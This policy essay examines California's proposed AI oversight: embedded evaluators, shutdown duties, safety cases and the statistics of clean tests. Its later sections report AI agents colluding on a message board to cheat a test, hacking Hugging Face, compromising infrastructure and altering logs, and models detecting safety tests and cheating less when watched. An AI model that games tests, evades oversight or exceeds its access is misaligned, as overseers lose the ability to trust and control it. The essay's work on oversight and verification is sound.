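Embedded evaluators would be new in AI, but other industries have long had similar arrangements. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy proposal for examiners inside AI companies, uses nuclear plants and large banks as models. It also cites the Pentagon's practice of stationing staff in contractors' factories to oversee work as it happens.

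The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began placing resident inspectors at power plants in the late 1970s and expanded the programme after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Federal rules require a plant to give inspectors office space and the same immediate access its own employees have. Staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived. Fees from the industry cover most of the NRC's budget, but the inspectors work for the NRC, and a plant cannot choose or dismiss them. The NRC limits how many years inspectors may stay at one plant so that they don't become too close to the people they inspect.

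Inspectors' full access did not prevent a serious failure at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. In March 2002, workers discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin inner lining held back the high-pressure cooling water. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, concluded in 2004 that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) should have found the corrosion but missed it because its inspections and assessments gave it an incomplete and inaccurate picture. Inspectors had seen signs of the leak but had not recognised how serious they were. The plant's operator had also given the NRC false information, and in 2006 it agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution.

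The number of accidents resident inspectors have prevented is hard to measure because every operating American plant has them, which leaves no comparison group. Davis-Besse shows that an inspector can see a problem every day and not recognize it if nobody has taught them what it means. This would be more likely in AI, where the signs of danger are less well understood than corrosion. An evaluator might read a log in which an agent edits its own records and mistake it for a routine software error. California would therefore need to pay evaluators enough to attract people who could otherwise work for the developers, and give them specialists to consult.

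### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

Boeing's 737 MAX shows the risk of having evaluators with inside access who depend on the company. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, delegates much of the checking to manufacturers' employees. Boeing appointed, paid and managed the employees who acted on the FAA's behalf.

The 737 MAX had software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated the nose was too high. The software relied on a single sensor at a time. Faulty readings set it off on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and 346 people died in the two crashes.

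The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported in September 2020 that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator in 2012 had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and had judged the result catastrophic. Several Boeing employees who worked on the FAA's behalf knew about this, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the agency, and no rule required them to. In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% were worried about the consequences of reporting it.

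These employees had better access than any NRC inspector and understood the aircraft well, so more access would not have helped. The problem was that they worked for Boeing and had no clear duty to pass on what they knew. In December 2020, Congress gave the FAA a say in who does this work and prohibited managers from interfering with it.

The two precedents suggest that an AI evaluator's independence depends only partly on who assigns them. A state-assigned evaluator who must send every finding through the developer's lawyers could end up in much the same position as the Boeing employees. Evaluators need to be able to report dangers directly to the state without the company's permission, and should be required to report serious ones. Rules on later employment also matter, because an evaluator who hopes to work for the developer may be reluctant to criticise it. Direct reporting can still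 protect trade secrets, because the state can keep the full report confidential and publish a redacted version.

### Could Congress override the states?

Even if California enacts AB 1, a federal law could keep it from taking effect. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. According to Newsweek, it would create a federal framework and, for three years after enactment, override state and local laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Nobody has formally introduced it. If Congress adopted it as written, it could conflict with California's proposed rules on testing and controlling AI development, and it might also threaten existing frontier AI laws such as SB 53.

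A single federal system has some advantages for this kind of checking. Federal agencies know more than any state about how foreign governments and terrorists might use a model, and a developer could have one evaluation team in its offices instead of one for each state. But if Congress overrode state laws immediately and gave its own rules the 18-month delay in the SAFE AI Act, developers would be under neither set of rules during the delay. The SAFE AI Act avoids this gap because it would leave stronger state laws in force, as would the MONITOR Act and Trahan's FRONTIER Act, according to Hashim and colleagues.

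## A duty to be able to shut a model down

Discovering that a model is dangerous helps an evaluator inside an AI company prevent harm only if someone can stop the model. EU law already requires a stop function in high-risk AI systems, and a self-driving car must be able to bring itself to a safe stop. California's legislature passed a bill in 2024 that would have imposed a comparable duty on developers of the largest models, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. In November 2026, Newsom's administration recommended a shutdown duty that goes further than the one he vetoed.

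### The "full shutdown" in SB 1047

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training began, the developer had to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown".

A full shutdown meant halting the model's training. It also meant halting the model itself and all its "derivatives", but only where the developer controlled them. Derivatives included exact copies, versions with a limited amount of further training, and copies combined with other software.

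If a developer ran a model on its own computers and on rented cloud servers, and also published the weights, a full shutdown would have stopped the copies it ran but not the copies other people had downloaded. A copy that a bank licensed and ran on its own servers is a harder case, especially if the developer could cancel the licence remotely. The bill did not define "controlled", so a court might have had to decide whether the developer controlled the bank's copy.

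The bill dealt with downloaded copies mainly by regulating the release of models. A developer could not publish a model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause or enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. Companies that rented out large computing clusters also had a shutdown duty. If a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the company had to be able to cut off the resources the customer used to train or run models. A cloud company could therefore have stopped some copies that the original developer could not.

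The bill would have required the developer's safety protocol to describe the conditions for a shutdown, and from 2026 an independent auditor would have checked compliance every year. But the bill did not expressly require anyone to rehearse a shutdown, so an auditor might have approved a procedure that nobody had tried. No state official could have ordered a shutdown directly, so the attorney general would have had to ask a court for an injunction.

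Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, as the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that the bill singled out models by their cost and computing power and ignored each system's actual risks. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, and that regulating only the largest could give the public "a false sense of security".

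That is a reasonable criticism of the bill's scope, since a small model trained on virus data could be more dangerous than a large one that writes advertisements. It is a weaker argument against the shutdown duty, because the possible danger of small models is no reason to leave large ones without a way to shut them down. But SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, has no such duty.

### Why the idea returned

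The idea came up again after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 during a test of their hacking ability. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, investigated in August. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports their finding that about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board between 7 and 13 July to help one another cheat on the test. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, most often to learn how the test was scored. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5% of the activity.

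The investigators agreed with OpenAI not to examine how well its safeguards worked, so their findings don't show how quickly OpenAI could have stopped the agents once it knew about them. But the findings show that a shutdown mechanism may have to stop hundreds of cooperating agents in separate environments. OpenAI has disclosed that agents had used unsanctioned message boards during training since May, and that the compromise of its own infrastructure continued after 13 July.

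On 18 September, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed *Executive Order N-9-26*, which cites agents that had hacked other companies, "in some instances undetected for months". The order gave the Government Operations Agency until 16 November to assess several changes to state law. One was a "kill switch" for frontier models, which independent verification organisations would check for effectiveness "on an ongoing basis". The order also moved the deadline for setting criteria for choosing these organisations from January 2028 to 1 May 2027.

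Newsom has said that vetoing SB 1047 was "the right decision at the time". State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, told the news organisation CalMatters that the risks had become "so much more tangible" since 2024.

### California's recommendations and AB 1

The agency published its recommendations on 18 November after consulting four outside experts, including Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Rob Reich of Stanford. According to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), companies would have to develop "verified risk-containment protocols" for shutting down their models. Independent testers would check safety during training, development and deployment, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state would also set baseline standards for all AI companies, partly addressing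 Newsom's earlier objection that SB 1047 ignored smaller models.

*Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the shutdown power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. This condition gives the company, which knows the system best, the first chance to act. It could also delay a shutdown if the company neither refuses nor acts, and says only that it is still investigating. A deadline, such as one hour, would establish when delay counts as refusal.

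AB 1 would let the California Office of Emergency Services issue emergency orders to contain a critical safety incident or to make a company disclose information about one, according to Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. AIAIAI.FYI's *California lawmakers introduce Assure Act to place auditors inside AI firms* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials could also stop the training of a model in an emergency.

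Suppose a developer notices that its agents have entered a hospital's computer network. Because lives are at risk, the developer would have one hour to report this. The Office of Emergency Services could then order it to disclose how many agents are running and what else they can reach. Without that disclosure, officials might order the company to stop the 20 agents in the hospital's network and never learn about 200 others working with them. After the disclosure, the office could order the company to stop all the agents, and an evaluator whom AB 1 would place there could check whether it had obeyed.

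The legislature can start work on the bill in January. Newsom is in his last weeks as governor, so his successor will probably decide whether to sign it. In early December, Newsom said he would issue an executive order to begin the administrative work before the bills pass, Lost Coast Outpost reports.

### How to verify a shutdown

An emergency order is useless if the company only then discovers that its shutdown mechanism doesn't work. The most detailed public proposal for checking compliance is a federal bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). Representative Ted Lieu introduced it on 23 July 2026, according to the official record of the U.S. House of Representatives. The bill would require companies to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts, and shut the whole system down.

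After an emergency order, the company would preserve the model's weights and operating data, notify users, and confirm that it had carried out the order. The Department of Homeland Security would then verify compliance through an audit, operating data, an on-site inspection or another forensic review. A company that disobeyed an order could owe up to $20 million a day.

That check happens during or after the emergency. To know beforehand whether the mechanism works, an outsider would have to test each part of it.

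The company first needs a list of every running copy of the model, with its location, version and purpose. Copies that researchers start for internal tests are the easiest to miss. An outsider can compare the list with records kept for other purposes, such as cloud bills and data on chip use. If the list accounts for 8,000 chips and the bills show 10,000, the company must explain what the other 2,000 were used for. The comparison can reveal large omissions, but not a stolen copy on someone else's hardware.

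Stopping an agent does not cancel the access it has acquired. An agent may hold passwords and digital keys for email accounts, code repositories and cloud servers, and a program it started on another computer may keep running without it. Gleb Tsipursky, a behavioural scientist, argues in CalMatters' *California will need more than a 'kill switch'* (2026) that safety rules should also cover "delegated authority", meaning an agent's power to act without approval for each step. One way to limit this authority is to make every key expire after an hour unless the company renews it, so that even an agent the company has not listed soon loses its access. An outsider can check this by trying a sample of keys after a shutdown rehearsal and confirming that none of them works.

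The company also needs a maximum time for stopping the model, because a checker can't measure compliance with a word like "promptly". If 1,200 agents each take one action every ten seconds, they take 7,200 actions in one minute and 108,000 in 15 minutes. Agents with internet access therefore need a shorter limit than a chatbot that only answers questions. The limit should run from when the order arrives, so that it includes the time taken to find an employee with the authority to act.

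The best evidence that a company can shut a model down is an unannounced rehearsal that an outsider observes. The company could stop all its internal agents, then shut down its data centres one at a time, moving customers to the others. Some rehearsals should assume that the usual controls have failed. In July, agents had compromised part of OpenAI's infrastructure, and a shutdown command that depends on compromised computers may never arrive. The company therefore needs a second method that the agents can't interfere with, such as having staff physically disconnect the servers.

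A shutdown log should be stored where the model cannot write to it. Greenblatt reports that agents altered some logs they could reach, although the investigators found no successful changes to the original transcripts they examined. The log should record when the shutdown order arrived, who acted on it and when each copy of the model stopped. The company should also keep the model's weights, because deleting them would make it harder to investigate what went wrong.

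Finally, some customers cannot safely lose the service without warning. A hospital that uses the model to sort urgent messages from patients needs a backup within minutes of a shutdown. The backup might be an older model from the same company, a competitor's model or extra staff. The older model is the easiest to arrange, but it may have the same fault.

An outsider could check most of this at intervals such as those below, which are only suggestions because no law yet sets any:

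| What the company must show | How an outsider could check | How often |
|---|---|---|
| It knows about every running copy | Compare the list with cloud bills and chip use | Automatically each day, with a full review every three months |
| Stopped agents lose their access | Try a sample of their keys | At every rehearsal |
| All copies stop within the time limit | Time a rehearsal without advance notice | Twice a year and after major technical changes |
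| The records are accurate | Compare the shutdown log with separate network records | At every rehearsal |
| Essential users can continue | Watch a hospital switch to its backup | Once a year |

The list of copies is the weakest part. A rehearsal can show that the company can stop every copy it has listed, but a company that deliberately hid a training run could still pass. Detecting the hidden run would require one of the deeper audits that Brundage and colleagues describe.

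### Copies that nobody can recall

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot shut down the copies that other people have made. A shutdown duty that covers only copies under the developer's control may therefore exclude the most dangerous ones, including those whose users have removed the safeguards.

SB 1047 would have addressed part of this problem by requiring computing cluster operators to stop copies running in commercial data centres. Because very large models need expensive hardware, many users rent it. The federal bill could also reach some companies that host another developer's model, because it covers businesses that operate a large model for others and earn at least $500 million a year from it. Neither approach would stop a government or a criminal group from running a copy on its own computers.

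The decisive check on a model with published weights has to come before release, and in making it the developer should assume that nobody can ever withdraw the model. A duty to be able to shut a model down is still worthwhile for models whose weights remain private. For example, the agents that broke into Hugging Face were running for OpenAI, so the limits on recalling published models did not apply to them.

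### Stopping too suddenly or too late

Shutting a model down suddenly can itself cause harm. When the export controls of June 2026 took effect, Anthropic cut off every customer because it could not verify nationality in real time, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*. The episode showed that a large developer can cut off its customers, but it did not test whether the developer could also stop its internal copies. It also showed that a company that cannot suspend particular users may have to suspend everyone.

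SB 1047 required developers to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure. The federal bill expands this into a series of steps, including slowing the model down, disabling one of its abilities, moving users to a backup or an earlier version, and shutting the model down completely. If agents misuse their internet access, for example, the company could cut that access while a hospital keeps using the model to sort messages. But a permanent exemption for hospitals would be a mistake, because a hospital's own system might be the faulty one. Tested backups make it possible to stop that system too.

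The objection that an order may come too late is harder to answer. Officials can't stop an attack that the developer hasn't noticed, and OpenAI didn't notice the July attack at first. Under the federal bill, the department must determine that an incident has occurred and consult two other parts of the government before it can issue an order. The bill also excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The July break-in grew out of such a test, so OpenAI could have argued that the emergency power did not apply.

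State orders should therefore be a last resort, after the developer's own monitoring. A developer could set its systems to pause any agent that contacts a computer outside an approved list until a person has reviewed what it did. This would cause false alarms, but pausing one research agent for ten minutes does little harm. Interrupting training loses at most an hour's work if the company saves its progress every hour. Even a late order can limit the damage when an incident lasts for weeks. If OpenAI had noticed the message boards in May and stopped the agents using them, the July attack might never have happened.

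### Preventing misuse of the power

An official with the power to shut down a company's main product could also use that power to punish the company for criticising the government, or threaten to use it during a contract dispute. The export controls on Anthropic make this a practical concern. An attacker who took control of the shutdown mechanism could also take down services that millions of people use, so no single person should be able to trigger a full shutdown.

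The federal bill contains several protections against misuse by officials. An order must be proportionate to the incident, and the department must explain it in a report to Congress. The company has 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, and the request fails if the department doesn't answer within five days. The company can also ask a federal appeals court to review the order within 60 days. The order stays in force while the department reconsiders it, which makes sense in a real emergency but is expensive if the department is wrong. A company that earns $10 billion a year from the model would lose about $137 million in revenue in five days without it.

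The bill sets no expiry date for an order, and the department that issued the order is the first to review it. State legislators could improve on this in AB 1 by having orders expire after, for example, 72 hours unless a judge extends them. Officials could then act within minutes, but would soon have to show a court the logs and explain why the model was still dangerous.

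## Safety cases and statistical evidence

An observer with a stopwatch can judge a shutdown rehearsal, but judging whether a model will help someone make a biological weapon takes many tests, records and expert opinions. Engineers in other industries combine such evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). The new UN rules for self-driving vehicles require it.

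### The parts of a safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) lists four parts of a safety case: the objectives a system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which they hold. Whoever writes the case starts with one broad claim and divides it into narrower claims that someone can check.

An author can easily leave out the argument that connects the evidence to the claim. Suppose a developer claims that its filter stops people who want to make a weapon, and attaches a report that the filter blocked 3,000 test requests. The report supports the claim only if the test requests resemble those that such people would send, so the developer has to explain why they do. Feakins and colleagues found a similar gap in a published template, which placed evidence directly under the claim that an AI system posed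 no risk of a new kind of cyberattack.

A safety case should also state which facts would prove it wrong, which safety engineers call defeaters. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) provides a checklist for finding them. Its questions include whether the safety case's writers have looked for evidence against their own claim, and whether a term such as "uplift" (the extra help a model gives an attacker) keeps the same meaning throughout.

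### Example: a safeguard against help with biological weapons

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents a detailed safety case for a model that could help a novice cause large-scale harm. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute. A simplified version for biological weapons might begin with the claim that a chatbot with its safeguards on adds no more than a stated amount to the harm expected from novices who try to make such weapons. Five narrower claims support this claim.

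| Supporting claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The model adds serious risk only by helping novices | Expert review of tests of the model's abilities | A trained biologist gets important help |
| The test requests cover what a novice would ask | Experts wrote them from known routes to a weapon | A route that nobody listed |
| Hired attackers, the "red team", get past the safeguards at least as easily as real novices would (weakest step) | The testers' skills, their pay for each success, and their results | A user publishes a method that the red team missed |
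| The model behaves in tests as it does in use | Comparison of test conversations with real ones | The model recognises tests and acts differently |
| The developer repairs a weakened safeguard within a month | Written procedures and rehearsals | A novice needs less than a month |

The claim about the red team is the weakest. A few dozen people working for several weeks have to represent everyone who will use the chatbot over the following years. One user who finds a reliable way around the safeguards can share it with all the others. The testers' skill and pay poorly predict what a much larger group will find.

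Clymer and colleagues would therefore keep the red team working after release and let it search social media and black markets for new ways to bypass the safeguards. The developer would have a month to repair the safeguards or restrict access. In a simulation where all the safeguards suddenly stopped working, the risk took three months to exceed the limit, so a month was enough. But the simulation used illustrative numbers, and the paper leaves open what to do about attacks that take only days.

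The developer must also turn the test results into an estimate of harm. Expected deaths per year equal the number of attempts per year, multiplied by the chance that an attempt succeeds and by the deaths each success would cause. The red team's results affect the estimated chance of success, because more novices will give up the longer it takes to get each answer past the safeguards.

Suppose experts expect ten attempts a year and 1,000 deaths from each successful one. If the chance of success is 0.1% without the chatbot and 0.2% with it, expected deaths rise from 10 to 20 a year, so the chatbot adds 10. If the limit is 15 added deaths a year, the safety case succeeds. If there are really 20 attempts a year, the chatbot adds 20 expected deaths and the case fails, although the safeguards are the same. The public has no reliable count of such attempts, and Clymer and colleagues describe their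 calculation as a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters".

### How researchers and developers have adapted the method

The UK AI Security Institute made safety cases a research topic in 2024. Its researchers' *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans and colleagues, 2024) sets out an argument that a model lacks the ability to carry out dangerous cyberattacks. This "inability argument" is the simplest kind, because a model that cannot cause a particular harm needs no safeguard against it. The argument fails once a later model has the ability, so the developer must then show that its safeguards work. Institute researchers have also sketched a case based on "control", showing that monitoring and restrictions would contain a model even if it tried to cause harm.

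Google DeepMind has made an inability argument for its Gemini models. *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness* describes tests of whether a model can work out facts about its own deployment and get around oversight. The paper argues that a model that fails these tests very likely cannot scheme, meaning deceive its developer to pursue a different goal.

A developer should revise such judgements when new evidence appears. In the system card, or safety report, for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low" because recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made the company less certain.

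*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, January 2026) reviews 112 studies and explains why methods from aviation and nuclear engineering do not transfer directly to AI. Engineers design an aircraft part to a specification, but developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it. An aircraft's software stays fixed after certification, while AI models change often, sometimes without notice from the supplier. Many AI tasks also lack a correct answer, so developers compare the system with the people or software it replaces. That comparison can be misleading if nobody checked how safe the old arrangement was.

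The paper offers templates that link each type of claim to suitable arguments and evidence and specify which changes should trigger an update. It applies them to a government system that uses AI to evaluate tenders. Templates make safety cases easier to compare, but a reviewer still has to judge whether the tests were demanding enough.

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering at the University of York, make the broader criticism that most safety cases for frontier models try to justify release by showing that tests found nothing wrong. Aircraft makers also have to explain the design decisions that reduced the chance of a crash. For a chatbot, the equivalent might be a decision to remove detailed virology from the training data. If the law requires a safety case only at release, regulators could miss such decisions, or learn of them when they are expensive to change. Feakins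 and colleagues would have developers begin the case before training and maintain it until they withdraw the system.

### The Nimrod inquiry

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Leaking fuel had touched a hot pipe. The manufacturers had completed a safety case for the aircraft the year before.

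*The Nimrod Review* (2009), an independent inquiry led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the Nimrod's safety case had missed the key dangers. The safety case took nearly four years, cost more than £400,000 and was "a lamentable job from start to finish", according to passages quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. People assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years. The inquiry concluded that the work had become "essentially a paperwork and 'tickbox' exercise" (quoted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*).

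Haddon-Cave (2017) told nuclear engineers in the speech *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that the manufacturers had left 40% of the risks open or poorly controlled, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. Engineers and crews at the Nimrod's base had no part in writing the safety case, and few knew it existed. Officials approved it during a PowerPoint presentation.

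This is the most serious criticism of safety cases because the document made things worse by giving people a reason to stop looking for the fault. An AI developer could make the same mistake if it treated a year without a disaster as proof that its chatbot was safe, and then collected only evidence that supported that conclusion.

Haddon-Cave called the method "invaluable" and wanted to keep it, but he proposed renaming the documents "risk cases" so that their writers would start from what could go wrong instead of assuming safety. He wanted them to be short and easy to understand, to concentrate on the largest dangers, and to draw on the people who operate the equipment. According to *Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), a statement issued that December, the Ministry of Defence accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases. However, Feakins and colleagues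 report that the ministry and other authorities later reviewed and rejected risk cases.

Haddon-Cave wanted fewer outside consultants because they knew little about how crews used the aircraft. That remedy needs adjusting for AI, because frontier developers already write their own safety cases and have an interest in a favourable conclusion. A regulator could leave the writing to the developer's engineers and pay an outside team to look for reasons the safety argument might fail. That team should examine the system itself, because Haddon-Cave also found that audits of safety cases tended to check process rather than substance.

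Software could help keep a safety case up to date. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) proposes linking claims to automatic monitors. A claim reopens for review when a monitor detects that an assumption no longer holds, or when confidence in the claim falls below a set level such as 95%. For example, a newly published way to bypass the weapons filter would reopen the claim about the red team. The researchers have built only the design-stage part of this system, for a hypothetical robot that inspects nuclear stores.

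### How many clean tests support a claimed failure rate

Much of the evidence in a safety case consists of tests that produced no failures. Statistics can show how low a failure rate these tests support.

Suppose every test has the same unknown probability of failure, p, and the tests are independent of one another. The chance of no failures in n tests is then (1 − p)^n. If p were high, a clean run would be very unlikely. At 95% confidence, a statistician rules out every value of p that would give a clean run less than 5% of the time. The highest value left is the solution to this equation:

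(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so n × p ≈ 3, or p ≈ 3/n.

If a filter blocks all 3,000 dangerous requests in a test, the upper limit on its failure rate is 3/3,000, or one in 1,000. The true rate may be much lower, but the test can't show that. If users send 50,000 such requests a year, as many as 50 could get through, consistent with the test result. To support a limit of one in a million, the filter would have to block three million test requests without a failure. A single failure among the 3,000 would raise the limit from 0.10% to about 0.16%.

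*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied the same calculation to self-driving cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

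The fleet would need far more driving to measure its own death rate precisely. If that rate were the same as for human drivers, estimating it to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Waymo's 127 million miles are therefore too few to compare its death rate with that of human drivers. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without one would be enough to show that the fleet's injury rate is no higher than the human rate.

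### Why a clean result can mislead

The formula works only if the tests are a random sample of real use, and 3,000 direct requests in English are not. The tests must also be independent. If a tester writes 100 versions of each of 30 ideas, the filter may block every version of an idea or miss them all. The 3,000 tests could then provide as little evidence as 30 independent tests, which would raise the upper limit from 0.1% to about 10%.

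Attackers make the problem worse because they search for failures. Suppose a filter misses one request in 1,000 at random. Someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success, since 1 − 0.999^1,000 is about 0.63. An attacker who learns from each refusal will probably need fewer attempts, and anyone who copies a successful method may need only one.

Changing the system also undermines earlier results. The developer in Clymer and colleagues' example updates its model and filters every 24 hours to block newly discovered attacks. These updates are good for safety, but 3,000 tests of Monday's version are not a sample of how Tuesday's version behaves. Earlier results remain useful if the change is small, though the formula can't be used to calculate how useful. The developer would have to repeat a smaller set of tests on each version and explain in the safety case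 why the older evidence still applies.

### Conformance as a rate

*Conformance as a Distribution* (DeVadoss, October 2026) proposes making these conditions part of the legal claim. It defines conformance as a failure rate for a fixed version of a system in a declared mix of uses. The claim has a confidence level, a monitoring rule and an expiry date. The operator would have to switch to a fallback, such as a human reviewer, if monitoring raises an alarm, the version changes or the claim expires.

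For example, a company might claim that its customer service agent makes a serious mistake in fewer than 5% of cases. To support this claim at a confidence level of 97.5%, an audit of 400 cases could find at most 11 serious mistakes. This limit is 2.75% of the sample, well below 5%, because an agent with a 5% error rate could make fewer mistakes in the sample by chance. The claim might then remain valid for the next 100,000 cases.

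The EU's declaration of conformity for recruitment software does not have to include such figures.

| | EU declaration after self-assessment | DeVadoss's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Main statement | The system meets the legal requirements | The system fails less often than a stated rate in a declared mix of uses |
| Confidence level | None required | Stated in the claim |
| Checks during use | Post-market monitoring under the provider's plan | Monitoring with an alarm rule set in advance |
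| Effect of a change | New assessment if the modification is substantial | The claim ends after any change to the approved configuration |
| Expiry date | None | Stated in the claim |

A claim of this kind would give a regulator something specific to test, but it could also give companies a reason to cheat by declaring an unusually easy mix of uses. DeVadoss proposes comparing the declared mix with real traffic, charging a penalty for the difference, and limiting repeated attempts to pass. In one simulation where companies could repeat the same audit every time they returned to the market, at least one unacceptable system passed over 24 attempts in 23% of the simulated histories.

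An overall rate can also hide poor results for a small group. In another simulation, a system failed 2% of the time for most users and 15% of the time for a group that made up 1% of all users. It passed a 400-case audit with a 5% limit about 85% of the time. Checking that group properly by sampling from all users would have required about 31,200 cases.

All these figures come from simulations, and nobody has tried the proposal on a real AI system. Ending the claim after every change would also burden a developer that updates its filters daily. The method suits frequent, recognisable mistakes better than rare catastrophes. A random sample of 400 ordinary conversations would probably contain no request for help with a biological weapon, so a regulator would still need a red team for that risk.

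### Models that recognise tests

The formula also assumes that a system behaves the same way whether or not someone is testing it. This may not hold for AI models, because many can recognise a test, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. Needham and colleagues reported it in leading models in 2025, and several studies in 2026 found it in a wider range of models.

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 37 open-weight models could distinguish test conversations from real ones. Twenty-four did better than chance. The best model scored 0.714 and people scored 0.819, where 0.5 is chance. Some of this ability came from recognising the format of benchmark questions. When the researchers separated the format from the purpose of the conversation, the best score fell to 0.622.

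A model may also internally distinguish tests from ordinary use without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found internal signals that separated test prompts from ordinary ones in all six models it examined. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the model's awareness of tests was significant and "not always verbalized". An auditor who searches a model's written reasoning for the word "test" will therefore miss some cases of this awareness.

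The ability to detect safety tests, or evaluation awareness, is spreading quickly. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the research lab Neo Research found it in Chinese models including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. According to *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026), Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

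A model's recognition that it is being tested matters for safety only if it changes the model's behaviour, and the evidence on this is mixed. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2 was given a task on which it could cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% after the researcher added a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The drop for Fable 5.2 is large, but it comes from one artificial task, and the researcher calls the result very tentative.

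Anthropic found a smaller effect in an earlier model. When it suppressed the internal signals linked to test awareness, the model cooperated modestly more often with misuse, according to a finding quoted in *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary by Mowshowitz. Ordinary safety tests may therefore have made that model look somewhat safer than it was.

OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a difference in the opposite direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but correct and incorrect descriptions of what the test measured moved the results substantially in opposite directions. A model may thus fail a test because it has misunderstood what the tester wants.

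Nayan and colleagues also report mixed results. They describe test scores as an optimistic upper bound on safety. Yet across 35 models, average compliance with harmful requests fell from 18% to 13% when the prompt mentioned a grader, and to 12% when it described the situation as real. Some models behaved less safely when the prompt called the situation hypothetical. A regulator therefore cannot correct for evaluation awareness by subtracting a fixed amount from every score.

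Running more tests does not solve the problem of a model that fails less often in tests than in use. If a model fails 0.1% of the time in tests and 2% of the time in use, three million tests will measure the 0.1% very precisely but will not measure the 2%. In deVadoss's simulations, a system with a true failure rate of 6% should have failed an audit with a 5% limit. When it recognised every test and made 60% fewer mistakes on them, it passed 74% of the time.

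DeVadoss proposes a "sealed audit" to prevent this. Before the system handles any cases, the auditor secretly selects which ones to grade and publishes an encrypted record of the choice. This prevents the system from detecting which cases count and the auditor from replacing them later. Under this audit, the same system passed only 0.2% of the time. The auditor must be independent of the developer and have access to real conversations, which would require strong privacy protection.

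Evaluation awareness also weakens the biological weapons safety case. In 2025, Clymer and colleagues argued that models did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to survive safety testing. That argument is harder to make for models such as Fable 5.2. Their other argument, that a model with its own goals would be unlikely to want to help novices make weapons, still seems reasonable. Evaluation awareness is also less of a problem when testing a separate filter than when testing the model's own refusals, because a small classifier is much less able to work out why someone sent a message.

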